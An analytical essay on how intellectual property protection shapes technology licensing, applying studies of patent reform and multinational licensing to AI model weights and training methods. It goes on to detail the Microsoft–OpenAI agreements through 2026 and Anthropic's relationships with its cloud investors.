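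The formula ignores the fact that strong laws also deter copying, so p should fall as r rises. L covers only the developer's own losses, so it excludes the harm a stolen model might do to other people unless the developer cares about that harm or has to pay for it. The formula also cannot explain why a company would release weights to everyone for free. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that a technology giant might do this to weaken its competitors.

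Ivus, Park and Saggi, in *Patent Protection and the Composition of Multinational Activity*, build a similar model that includes time. A company earns profits from a licence every year until someone copies the technology, which happens sooner if the licensee is unaffiliated. Suppose the company discounts future profits at 10% a year, and the annual rate of copying is 10% through an affiliate and 25% through an unaffiliated licensee (these numbers are also invented). To be worth the same to the company, the unaffiliated licence must earn (10 + 25) / (10 + 10), or 1.75, times as much each year as the affiliate's. If stronger patents halve both rates of copying, the ratio falls to 1.5.

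Ivus and colleagues separate two effects of stronger rights. The appropriability effect is that companies license more technology to everyone, because they keep more of the profit. The internalisation effect is that companies rely less on affiliates, because unaffiliated licensees have become safer. Both effects increase licensing to unaffiliated companies. Licensing to affiliates could rise or fall, because the first effect increases it and the second reduces it.

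The balance depends on how hard the technology is to imitate. Ivus and colleagues expect patents to matter less for complex products, which are difficult to copy even without legal protection. Complexity here means how hard the product is to make, which can be very different from how hard it was to invent. A drug may take years of research to discover and then be simple to manufacture. Model weights are an extreme case because they are hard to develop but easy to copy. Training methods are closer to a complex product, because a recipient may need the engineers' experience to make them work. That makes them harder to steal, but also harder to describe in a contract.

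### Higher prices and substitutes for law

Stronger rights may encourage an owner to deal with unaffiliated companies, but they may not increase the number of people who use the technology. Arrow argued that information should ideally be free once it exists, because another person can use it at almost no extra cost. An owner with secure rights charges for it, so some people who would have benefited go without. Arrow also observed that weak rights discourage invention but help existing information spread.

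Stronger rights can also affect how many licences an owner grants. Ivus and colleagues describe two opposing incentives. Secure rights make licensees cheaper to monitor, which encourages the owner to grant more licences. They also make a local monopoly more valuable, so the owner may prefer to sell one exclusive licence at a high price. The host country does not necessarily gain from stronger rights. In Markusen's model, enforcement benefits both the multinational and the country if it leads the company to produce there instead of exporting. If the company already has a subsidiary there, enforcement mostly transfers money from the local manager to the multinational, and the country is no better off or is worse off.

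Owners can also protect themselves without relying much on the law, by revealing information in stages. Burstein's *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property* (*Texas Law Review*, 2012) describes how small biotechnology companies do this when they sell the rights to experimental drugs. A company starts with an informal presentation on the disease, the market and some early results. After a confidentiality agreement, it reveals more about how well the drug works. It shares raw data on effectiveness and toxicity once the two sides have outlined a deal. It generally withholds the chemical structure until they negotiate the contract, though a few people or an independent team may see it earlier.

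Patents offer little protection at this stage, because competitors may be able to design a slightly different molecule. Buyers refrain from stealing ideas partly because there are few large drug companies, and one that cheated would hear about fewer new drugs. The seller is also years ahead in development, so stealing the idea would save the buyer little time. The parties almost never sue over the confidentiality agreements, which mainly signal that the relationship has become more serious. Burstein bases this account on interviews with one company and a review of its documents, and offers it as proof that such methods exist, without claiming to know how common they are.

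A valuable reputation lowers p. If the unaffiliated company in the example had so much future business to lose that its p fell from 0.5 to 0.2, the developer would gain 34 from licensing to it even at r = 0.2, compared with 19 from the affiliate. A head start lowers L, because the owner has something better by the time a rival has copied the technology. *Endogenous Appropriability* treats formal rights and fast execution as substitutes, so a start-up that relies more on one needs the other less. Speed should be especially useful in AI, where a model can lose much of its commercial value within a year.

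Secrecy is another substitute. Burstein cites a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing, in which companies in most industries put the most emphasis on secrecy and being first, and the least on patents. *Little patents and big secrets* (Anton and Yao, 2004) presents a model in which, when legal protection is limited, innovators protect large inventions mainly through secrecy and rivals do not bother to imitate small ones.

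In some theoretical models, an owner can profit from disclosing an idea or technology even without legal rights to it. *Expropriation and Inventions* (Anton and Yao, 1994) shows that an inventor with little money can reveal an idea to a buyer, negotiate afterwards and still expect a sizable share of its value. The buyer pays because the inventor could otherwise take the idea to a competitor. In *Share to Scare* (Jansen, 2023), one of two competitors may share its technology with the other if the signal this sends helps it more than being copied hurts it.

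### What the theory predicts

Buckley and Casson warn that internalisation theory can become a tautology. If a company keeps its technology inside the group, an economist can always say the benefits must have exceeded the costs. To test the theory, researchers need to measure the strength of protection and the ease of copying separately from the choice they are trying to explain.

With those measurements, they could check whether stronger protection in a country leads owners to license more technology to unaffiliated companies there. The effect should be larger for products that are easy to copy and stay valuable for years. Licensing to affiliates could move either way, so studying affiliates alone would provide little evidence about internalisation. *Intellectual Property Rights and Foreign Technology Licensing in Developing Countries*, which covers firms in 42 economies, does not fit the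 first prediction, because it associates stronger protection with more licensing by affiliated firms but not by unaffiliated ones.

For AI, the theory implies that legal protection should affect the licensing of weights more than hosted access. If export rules and the partner's security are the same, developers should be more willing to license weights to an unaffiliated company in a country where they could recover their losses in court. They should also become more willing to show reasoning traces if courts begin to enforce bans on distillation reliably. A developer that refuses to license its weights to any unaffiliated company, however strong the local law, probably has some other reason or expects a loss too large to recover in any court.

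## What studies of other industries found

Economists have tested these predictions mainly by looking at how American companies responded when other countries strengthened their patent laws. Most studies found that licensing increased, but their results differ on whether the extra technology went mainly to affiliates or to unaffiliated companies. None of the studies measured transfers of AI models.

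### Patent reforms in 16 countries

Branstetter, Fisman and Foley (2006), in *Do Stronger Intellectual Property Rights Increase International Technology Transfer?*, studied 16 countries that reformed their laws between 1982 and 1999. They measured technology transfer by the royalties that affiliates in those countries paid to their American parent companies. Royalties rose by more than 30% where the parent had used US patents extensively before the reform.

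The figures come from surveys by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), an American government agency. Companies have to answer, and the government may not use an individual company's answers to tax or investigate it. In a 2003 draft, Branstetter and colleagues counted more than 5,000 affiliates operating in 12 countries in 1999. The average affiliate paid its parent $1.1 million in royalties that year, up from $182,000 in 1982.

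Legal reform cannot explain all of this sixfold rise, since affiliates also grew and their parents had more technology to offer. Branstetter and colleagues therefore compared each affiliate with itself before and after its host country's reform. Their equation, simplified, is:

log(royalties) = affiliate effect + year effect + country trend + controls + a × reform + b × (reform × patent-heavy parent)

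"Reform" is 0 before the country changes its law and 1 afterwards. The affiliate effect captures an affiliate's permanent characteristics, the year effect captures events that affect every affiliate at once, and the country trend captures steady growth in one country. The controls include tax rates, income per head and limits on foreign investment. A parent is patent-heavy if it had more patent applications than the median parent just before the reform. After a reform, royalties change by roughly *a* + *b* for affiliates with patent-heavy parents and by roughly *a* for other affiliates.

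The increase in royalties came mostly from affiliates of companies with many patents. Patent reform should matter most to those companies, so this suggests that the reforms contributed to the increase. But a country may open its economy in other ways while reforming its patent law, and patent-heavy parents may also have responded more strongly to those changes. Many countries reformed under pressure from the United States or other trading partners, so they probably did not reform because technology was already arriving.

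The estimate was fairly stable as the sample grew. In the 2003 draft, Branstetter and colleagues estimated the increase for patent-heavy parent companies at 24% to 28%. In a 2004 version, they instead reported the gap between the two groups of affiliates, which was more than 20%.

*Intellectual Property Rights and International Technology Transfer*, a summary of the study by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, gives a plausible explanation for why patents affect the transfer of know-how, much of which companies keep secret. Patents would protect this secret knowledge indirectly. A company that sends advanced technology to an affiliate has to teach local engineers things that it left out of its patents. If an engineer takes that knowledge to a local rival, the rival will probably need the patented parts as well, and the company can sue it for using them.

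### Whether prices rose or more technology moved

Royalty payments can rise without any increase in technology transfer, because they depend on price as well as quantity. Suppose an affiliate pays $100,000 for each of ten technologies, or $1 million in all. If its payments rise by 30%, it may be using 13 technologies at the old price or the same ten at $130,000 each.

Opponents of patent reform in developing countries expected higher prices and argued that stronger rights would mostly move money to multinationals. The model in Branstetter and colleagues' 2003 draft predicts that stronger protection will increase prices and profits as well as technology transfer. The draft also cites McCalman (2001), who calculated that making patent laws uniform would shift large sums between countries, with especially large gains for the United States.

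To test whether parent companies transferred more technology, Branstetter and colleagues looked at research spending by affiliates. Affiliates have traditionally used research to adapt the parent's technology to local conditions, so their spending should rise when they receive more of it. Research also costs the corporate group money, whereas a royalty only moves money within the group. In the draft, research spending by affiliates of patent-heavy parents rose by about 28% after a reform. Foreigners also filed more patents in the reforming countries, while residents did not.

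The research spending is better evidence than the patent filings, because foreigners might file more patents once a patent is worth having, even if they would have brought the same technology anyway. Branstetter and colleagues concluded that at least part of the growth in royalties reflected new technology. The 30% figure measures payments, not how much more technology the affiliates received.

Taxes are another complication, because a parent can shift profit out of a high-tax country by charging its affiliate there a higher royalty. American tax law requires these royalties to reflect fair market value, but other economists have found that taxes still influence the amounts companies report. Branstetter and colleagues controlled for the difference in corporate tax rates and for taxes on the royalties themselves. Payments between unaffiliated companies do not have this problem.

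Royalties also don't measure technology that spreads without payment. In a 1993 model by the economist Elhanan Helpman, described in the 2003 draft, companies in poorer countries acquire technology by imitating it, and stronger rights slow this down. If a former imitator buys a licence, royalties rise even though no additional company has the technology. If it can't afford a licence, it goes without the technology, and the royalty figures don't reflect that loss. NBER notes that the study did not examine what happened to local companies that the reforms may have displaced.

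### Affiliates or unaffiliated companies

In the 2003 draft, Branstetter and colleagues also examined royalties from unaffiliated companies and found much less evidence of an increase. Payments rose measurably only for American companies that had no affiliate in the country before its reform. A company that already had a subsidiary there may have sent more technology through it instead. They suggest that transfers within a company are cheaper, that some local firms lack the skill or capital to use the technology, and that foreign courts can't perfectly enforce complicated contracts. Their data on unaffiliated companies start in 1987, so the test is weaker for earlier reforms.

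Smith (2001), in *How do foreign patent rights affect US exports, affiliate sales, and licenses?*, found instead that strong patent rights increased both the sales of American affiliates and licensing, particularly in countries that were good at imitation. The effect was larger for knowledge that left the company than for knowledge that stayed inside it, as internalisation theory predicts. But Branstetter and colleagues objected that earlier cross-country studies in general mostly used measures of protection that hardly changed over time, and often ignored enforcement. A country with strong patents may also have richer customers and better courts, so it is difficult to tell which of these attracted the licences.

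Ivus and colleagues tested their model, described in the previous section, on both kinds of recipient. Using BEA data, they followed 1,185 American companies that operated in 44 developing countries between 1993 and 2009. They measured each country's patent strength with an index based on legislation, court decisions and enforcement mechanisms, and used the score from four years earlier so that new licences could not influence it.

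Ivus and colleagues also needed a measure of how hard each product is to imitate. Experts had rated 809 occupations by how much complex problem-solving they involve. For each of 15 types of high-technology goods, the researchers averaged the ratings of the jobs involved in making them. Machinery and electronics scored high, and pharmaceuticals scored lower.

Stronger patents increased licensing to unaffiliated companies by a similar proportion for every type of product. If a country's score on the patent index rose by 10%, this licensing rose by about 3%. The effect on affiliates depended on the product:

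percentage change in affiliate licensing for each 1% rise in the index = 1.389 − 4.162 × complexity

Product complexity ranged from 0.18 to 0.42 in the sample. A 10% rise in the index increased licensing to affiliates by about 6% for the simplest products and reduced it by 3% to 4% for the most complex. The effect changed from positive to negative at a complexity of about 0.33.

When patents became stronger, companies that made complex products shifted towards unaffiliated licensees, as internalisation theory predicts, while companies that made simple products shifted towards their own affiliates. Ivus and colleagues explain that simple products are so easy to copy that sending them even to an affiliate is risky. Stronger patents reduced this risk, so these companies transferred more to their affiliates, which they already preferred to outside licensees.

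A country may strengthen patent protection because licensing is already growing, so Ivus and colleagues looked for a cause of reform unrelated to licensing. After the 1995 trade agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), developing countries that had never been British or French colonies strengthened patent protection more than those that had. When the researchers used only this difference to predict reform, they found the same shifts between affiliates and unaffiliated companies.

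The result for unaffiliated companies is less certain. *Patent Protection and the Industrial Composition of Multinational Activity*, an earlier working paper by Ivus, Park and Saggi, found that patent reform attracted more licensing to unaffiliated companies, especially for simple products. In the published version, the difference between simple products and others is not statistically significant. Both versions measure licensing by value, which makes it hard to separate price from quantity. The published version acknowledges that stronger patents may improve the owner's bargaining position and recommends a study of prices.

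Park and Lippoldt (2005), in *International Licensing and the Strengthening of Intellectual Property Rights in Developing Countries*, provide some evidence that stronger rights increase licensing to unaffiliated companies. They compared patents, copyright, trademarks and the quality of enforcement, and found that stronger rights increased licensing overall and that patents had the strongest effect. However, the study of 42 economies mentioned in the previous section found no such link for unaffiliated companies. On balance, stronger patents probably encourage licensing to unaffiliated companies, but the evidence that they favour those companies over affiliates is mixed and depends on the product.

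In China, whether an owner licenses its technology to an affiliate or to an outside company can be a poor guide to how much it trusts the law. In 2014 American companies earned about 70 cents from unaffiliated licensees there for every dollar from affiliates, according to Ivus and colleagues. They also mention China's policy of requiring multinationals to share technology with local companies as a condition of entering the market. A company that licensed its technology for this reason may have had little confidence in Chinese courts and accepted the risk because it wanted Chinese customers. Joint ventures with Chinese companies are even harder to classify. The BEA counts a foreign business as an affiliate if an American company holds at least 10% of its voting shares, so a venture that a Chinese partner controls can appear in the data as an affiliate.

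### Ownership stakes and licence terms

Companies can also respond to weak protection by changing the form of a deal. Oxley (1999), in *Institutional environment and the mechanisms of governance*, studied when companies in an alliance chose a joint venture, in which they share ownership, over a contract alone. According to a summary by Ivus and colleagues, American companies tended to choose joint ventures when their partners were in countries with weak protection. Hagedoorn and colleagues (2005) later found the same for research partnerships in a wider range of industries.

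Oxley nevertheless found that the main influences were characteristics of the deal itself, such as how hard it is to specify in a contract what the partner may do with the technology, and to check that the partner complies. If neither side could describe the technology precisely enough for a judge to enforce the agreement, a company might therefore want shared ownership even in a country with excellent courts.

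Anand and Khanna (2000), in *The Structure of Licensing Contracts*, found consistent differences between industries in a large set of licences. Some industries used exclusive licences more often, or licensed more often to companies the owner already had a relationship with. Anand and Khanna attribute these differences to intellectual property rights being stronger in some industries than in others. Ivus and colleagues object that a country's patent law is largely the same for every industry, and that industries differ in how much they depend on it. They cite surveys from the 1980s suggesting that patents increased the cost of imitation by 30 to 40 percentage points for drugs, but only by 7 to 15 points for electronics.

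Stronger rights do not seem to affect whether a licence is exclusive. Ivus and colleagues report that Aulakh and colleagues (2010) found no statistically significant effect in licences between unaffiliated companies. The two opposing incentives described in the previous section may cancel each other out.

*Patent Protection, Complementary Assets, and Firms' Incentives for Technology Licensing* (Arora and Ceccagnoli, 2006) used a 1994 survey of industrial research in the United States and found that better protection can even reduce licensing. Where patents were more effective, companies that lacked the specialised assets needed to commercialise their technology were more likely to license it, but companies that had those assets took out more patents and licensed less.

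This fits Teece's account of who profits from an innovation. A company with its own factories and sales force can use a secure patent to keep competitors out and sell the product itself. A company without them needs a partner, and a secure patent makes working with one safer. The survey covers one country at one time, so Arora and Ceccagnoli could compare companies and industries but not observe how the same company behaved before and after a reform.

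### What companies keep out of weakly protected countries

Figures for total investment in a country may not show a change in what companies send there. Javorcik's *The composition of foreign direct investment and protection of intellectual property rights* used data on individual companies that invested in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. It found that weak protection deterred investors in industries that depend heavily on technology. Weak protection also encouraged investors to set up distribution projects instead of local production, which requires sharing knowledge of how to make the product. The sample covers a single region during its transition from communism, when much else about the business environment was changing.

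Edwin Mansfield asked companies about this more directly in a 1994 survey for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that works with private companies. In a press release on a follow-up report, IFC said that intellectual property protection often had a significant effect on how much technology companies transferred, and what kind, in relatively high-technology industries such as chemicals, pharmaceuticals, machinery and electrical equipment. Surveys like this can reveal motives that royalty data cannot, but executives who want stronger patents have a reason to exaggerate how much patents matter.

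The danger of imitation also depends on whether anyone in the importing country is able to imitate, so an exporter loses little from weak patents where few can. Smith (1999), in *Are weak patent rights a barrier to US exports?*, examined manufacturing exports from American states in 1992 and found that weak patents reduced exports only to countries that posed a strong threat of imitation, such as China.

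Some researchers found that stronger patent protection had little or no effect on foreign investment. In the 2003 draft, Branstetter and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Maskus and Eby-Konan that found none. Maskus (1998) argued that this was because such studies looked at investment alone, when companies can also export or license. His own results showed a positive effect, but only in more developed countries. If a company responds to stronger protection by licensing its technology instead of building a factory, that choice might contribute to a finding of no effect.

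Companies also do research in countries with weak protection, which seems to contradict the theory. Zhao (2006), as described by Ivus and colleagues, argues that multinationals in countries such as China and India use their internal organisation as a substitute for legal protection. They can divide a complex technology so that the part developed in one country is of limited use without knowledge held elsewhere in the company.

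To test this, Zhao looked at which earlier patents a company's patents cite. If most of the citations are to the company's own patents, its research probably builds on knowledge that outsiders lack. The share of self-citations was higher for multinationals that did research in countries with weak intellectual property protection, and their researchers collaborated more across borders. However, citations don't cover unpatented work. Zhao's study also covers only affiliates, but some multinationals license to unaffiliated companies in China and India, which Ivus and colleagues find just as puzzling.

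### How long a product stays valuable

Patent protection should matter less to companies whose products will be obsolete before anyone can copy them. Ivus and colleagues report that Bilir (2014) made this argument in a study of where multinationals located their manufacturing. When Ivus and colleagues added product life to their own analysis, they found relatively more licensing to unaffiliated companies in industries with short-lived products. Stronger patents shifted licensing towards unaffiliated companies mainly in industries where products lasted longer.

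AI models age very quickly, but protection from copying can still matter because its value depends on how long copying takes compared with the life of the product. If a machine would sell for ten years and competitors need four years to copy it, the owner has the market to itself for 40% of the machine's life. If a model is valuable for 12 months and a competitor takes ten months to match it, the owner has the market to itself for 83% of the model's life. If someone copies the weights after one month, the figure is 8%.

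A training method that takes a competitor many months to reproduce may be obsolete by the time the competitor can use it. Rapid obsolescence does little to protect model weights, because a thief can copy them as soon as he has access.

### How far the findings carry over to AI

The table below gives the main findings and how well each one fits AI.

| Study | Evidence | Finding | Fit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
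| Branstetter and colleagues | Royalties from affiliates in 16 reforming countries, 1982–1999 | Payments rose by more than 30% where parents used patents heavily | Weak: developers protect weights through secrecy |
| Ivus and colleagues | Licensing by 1,185 American companies in 44 developing countries, 1993–2009 | More licensing to unaffiliated companies; the effect on affiliates depends on complexity | Partial: weights resemble simple products, and training methods resemble complex ones |
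| Smith | American affiliate sales and licences abroad | Larger effect on knowledge that leaves the company | Partial: the effect was greatest where imitators were capable |
| Park and Lippoldt | Licensing in developing countries in the 1990s | Positive overall, and strongest for patents | Weak: the right that mattered most is one that developers use little for weights |
| Oxley | Alliances between companies | More shared ownership where protection is weak, but the deal itself matters more | Partial: training methods are also hard to describe in a contract |
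| Anand and Khanna | Licensing contracts in several industries | Terms differ consistently between industries | Partial: a warning against applying one industry's pattern to another |
| Arora and Ceccagnoli | Survey of American industrial research, 1994 | Better patents increase licensing only by companies that lack complementary assets | Good: developers differ greatly in the assets they own |
| Javorcik | Foreign investors in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union | Weak protection favours distribution over production | Good: hosted access also supplies a product without the means to make it |
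| Zhao | References in multinationals' patents | Companies rely more on internal knowledge where protection is weak | Good for training methods, poor for weights |
| Bilir | Location of multinationals' factories | Protection matters less for short-lived products | Good only if copying is slow |

The biggest difference is the legal right involved. Branstetter and colleagues left reforms of trade secret law out of their 2003 draft, along with copyright reforms that affected software. Ivus and colleagues also measured only patents, but they suggest further research on trade secrecy and cite Lippoldt and Schultz (2014). A reform of trade secret law might change licensing less than a similarly ambitious patent reform, because the owner of a trade secret has to prove wrongdoing, which xAI failed to do against OpenAI.

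Ivus and colleagues also studied a different kind of good, manufactured products, none of which scored below 0.18 for complexity. Model weights might score zero, because copying a file requires no manufacturing skill, but applying the equation to them would extend it well beyond the products studied. At a score of zero, it would predict that a 10% rise in the patent index increases licensing to affiliates by about 14%. The direction of this effect may still be informative. If weights behave like other products that are easy to copy, better legal protection could lead developers to place more weights with their own subsidiaries before they trust unaffiliated companies.

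Zhao's findings do not fit weights well, because a complete copy is useful on its own, but they fit methods better. A developer could give a foreign research office one part of its training process and keep the rest at home, so an engineer who left for a competitor would take only that part.

Javorcik's result suggests that a developer may prefer hosted access where intellectual property protection is weak. The comparison is limited, because a distributor's customer can take the product apart, while a hosted model's customer can only study its answers. The popularity of hosting is not evidence for her finding, since developers also have commercial reasons to host.

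Arora and Ceccagnoli's result could explain why developers with different assets respond differently to the same law. If protection improved, Google might prefer to serve more customers itself, since it has its own data centres and sells cloud computing to businesses. A developer that depends on other companies' data centres might instead license its weights more widely. But even a company with extensive assets may license a model when the other side controls something it lacks, as Google did to gain access to Apple's customers.

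The studies are least helpful on equity partners. In the BEA data, the owner of the technology holds shares in the company that receives it. In AI, the company that receives the technology usually holds shares in the developer, as Microsoft does in OpenAI. Owning part of a licensee lets a company vote on how the licensee behaves and share in its earnings, but a developer gains neither right when the licensee owns part of it. Oxley's finding that companies use shared ownership where law is weak therefore does not apply directly to these investments.

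A study that repeated this research for AI would need a better measure than royalties. DeepSeek transferred a very large amount of technology when it let anyone download the weights of R1, but the transfer would count as zero in a study based on royalties. Revenue from hosted access is also misleading, because prices change quickly. If a developer halves its price and customers send three times as many queries, revenue rises by only 50%. Those queries may also transfer very little technology unless a customer uses the answers to train another model.

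The researchers would also need a legal change whose effects they could study. The main American, European and British trade secret statutes date from 2016 to 2018, before companies began selling access to large language models, so the researchers could not compare that market before and after the statutes. China revised its law in 2025, but American restrictions on technology exports to China would make the effect hard to isolate. Court rulings may offer a better opportunity. If a court upheld a ban on distillation, for example, researchers could check whether developers under its jurisdiction began to show more of their models' reasoning while developers elsewhere did not.

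## Licensing to companies that own a stake

OpenAI gave Microsoft, its largest shareholder, rights to its models, their weights and the confidential methods used to develop them, while ordinary customers could only send queries to the models. Amazon and Google own large stakes in Anthropic but appear to have much narrower rights to its technology. All five companies are American, so differences in national law cannot explain the contrast.

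### Microsoft's licence before 2025

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, with $1 billion. OpenAI said it needed a lot of capital for computing, but building a product to raise it would mean changing its focus, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI's charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

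Microsoft's commercial rights would end if OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that a contract needs a more concrete test for AGI than OpenAI's charter provides. According to documents reported by The Information, the companies agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would count as having reached AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits it owed its earliest investors, about $100 billion. OpenAI therefore could not end Microsoft's rights until its systems could generate enough profit to pay Microsoft in full.

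Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation", as well as the people, computing power and data. The quotation appears in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

Using those rights may have been harder than Nadella suggested. Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly lacks the know-how to fully leverage OpenAI's tech* cites an unnamed source who said that OpenAI did not have to share products until it had finished them. OpenAI could therefore share a product so late that Microsoft could announce it the same day but would struggle to build on it. The source added that Microsoft's repeated requests for help understanding the technology frustrated OpenAI.

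This is one person's account, but it fits the FTC's evidence. One company told the FTC that employees working inside the partner's teams were "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology.

Microsoft's broad licence also complicated OpenAI's dealings with other companies. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to buy Windsurf, which makes an AI coding tool, for $3 billion. Windsurf's chief executive reportedly did not want Microsoft, which sells a competing tool, to get access to his company's technology.

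### October 2025: separate terms for models and methods

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement in October 2025, while OpenAI was reorganising as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to reorganise, according to Windows Central. Microsoft supported the change and ended up with about 27% of the company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

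Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032, according to *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025). The rights would cover models that OpenAI develops after reaching AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but OpenAI did not specify the guardrails.

Microsoft's rights to "research IP" would end sooner, at the end of 2030 or when a panel of independent experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI, whichever came first. OpenAI defined research IP as "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" and included models that it intended only for research or internal use.

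Research IP excluded weights, model architecture, inference code, fine-tuning code and data-centre technology. OpenAI said that Microsoft "retains these non-Research IP rights". In notes on the announcement, Lockwood asks whether this means that Microsoft has rights to both research and non-research IP on different terms, which is the most natural reading. The rights to weights presumably last through 2032, since Microsoft cannot run a model without them, but OpenAI gave no separate date. It also did not mention the code for a model's initial training, which probably counts as a confidential method.

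Microsoft could apparently use OpenAI's technology to build its own models, while ordinary customers generally may not use even a model's answers to do so. The agreement allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do this before anyone declared that AGI had been reached, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, which OpenAI said were far larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

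OpenAI did not explain why the rights to methods would end first. One plausible reason is that Microsoft needs weights to serve its customers, while methods mostly help it build competing models. Methods are also harder to take back because engineers remember them after a licence ends, so an earlier end date limits how much Microsoft learns.

Because internal models are classified as research IP, OpenAI can apparently keep a model from Microsoft by using it only internally once Microsoft's rights to research IP end.

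The agreement excluded OpenAI's consumer hardware from Microsoft's rights. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. The agreement allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria, which suggests its obligations to Microsoft had previously restricted public releases.

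AGI mattered less under this agreement than before. If the panel verified that OpenAI had achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its exclusivity, its access to new methods and its share of OpenAI's revenue, but it would keep its rights to models and products. OpenAI could no longer trigger these changes by declaring AGI itself.

### April 2026: the end of exclusivity

Until April 2026, companies other than Microsoft could sell some OpenAI products but could not host ordinary queries to OpenAI's models. In February, OpenAI announced a $50 billion deal with Amazon, but Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that Microsoft's licence remained exclusive. Even when a customer came through Amazon, Microsoft's Azure cloud service would host any "stateless" query, meaning one that the model handles without stored information from earlier queries.

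The arrangement did not last. Microsoft was concerned that OpenAI's plan to sell products on Amazon's cloud would violate their contract, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to want new terms. Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote that the partnership had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are", in a leaked memo quoted in Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious*.

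On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud company, but it must launch them on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot support them and chooses not to.

Microsoft stopped sharing its revenue with OpenAI, which had received 20% of what Microsoft earned from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. OpenAI will continue to share its own revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap that neither company has disclosed. A person familiar with the deal told the Financial Times that the rate is 20% and that it also applies to sales through rival clouds. At that rate, Microsoft would receive $20 of every $100 that customers pay OpenAI for queries on Amazon's cloud, until total payments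 reach the cap.

OpenAI said these payments are "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison interprets as the end of the AGI clause. *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026), a Financial Times article republished by The Irish Times, confirms that the companies removed the clause. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty".

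OpenAI did not mention research IP in its April announcement, but it told the Financial Times that it had "established a wind-down process to no longer transfer frontier research IP", except where Microsoft needs it to sell OpenAI's technology. OpenAI did not specify when the process would finish, who would decide what Microsoft needs, or whether Microsoft may keep using the methods it has already learned. The exception could be broad, because running a model cheaply or fine-tuning it for a customer may require some knowledge of how OpenAI developed it.

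| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Rights through 2032, exclusive until verified AGI | Rights through 2032, not exclusive |
| Weights, architecture, inference and fine-tuning code | Microsoft keeps its rights; no separate end date | No separate terms announced |
| Confidential methods and internal-only models | Rights until verified AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | OpenAI is winding down transfers; end date not public |
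| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Continue until verified AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a cap, whatever the technology |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | 20% of its sales of OpenAI's models on Azure | None |
| Hosting of ordinary queries | Azure only, except for US national security customers | Any cloud, with new products launching first on Azure |

The owner of a technology normally receives royalties from the company that uses it. Here OpenAI owns the technology but pays Microsoft. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reports that Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI, including the revenue share, in the year to June 2026. Royalty data would therefore miss this transfer of technology, as they would DeepSeek's release of R1.

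### Anthropic's three cloud partners

Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which have invested in it. Each cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. These sales made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. The figures come from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before its planned stock market listing, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

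Anthropic's spending on sales, marketing and partnerships rose from $120 million in the first half of 2025 to $3.2 billion in the first half of 2026. Fees to companies that resell its models accounted for $2.7 billion of the increase. Sales through the three clouds made up about $7.8 billion of Anthropic's $16.29 billion in revenue that half-year. If nearly all the fees went to those clouds, they kept roughly a third of what their customers paid for the models.

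In the prospectus, Anthropic describes the cloud companies as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". It warns that these companies can see its pricing and commercial terms and could favour their own models. Anthropic also depends on them for computing, and has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity.

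Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic give them little formal control. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has no board seat or right to send an observer, according to Mint's *Explained*. Google's shares carry no votes either. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who analysed the prospectus, notes that Anthropic's founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. Anthropic has capped Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own cap.

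Amazon has some influence over Anthropic. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, examined Amazon's investment in Anthropic in *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) and found that Amazon had the right to consult Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision* adds that Anthropic must notify Amazon of a potential change of control early enough for Amazon to make a counteroffer.

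### Rights to Claude's weights

Anthropic uses Amazon's data centres to train and run Claude, so the weights must be on machines that Amazon owns. Owning the machines does not by itself give Amazon the right to copy, inspect or alter the weights.

The CMA found that Anthropic had given Amazon a non-exclusive licence to use its models in Amazon's services. Amazon told the CMA that its engineers would use the models through Bedrock, the service it sells to customers. Such a licence lets Amazon build Claude into its products without giving its engineers the weights. It therefore does not necessarily contradict *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), in which the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner describes Amazon as a distributor without direct rights over Anthropic's intellectual property.

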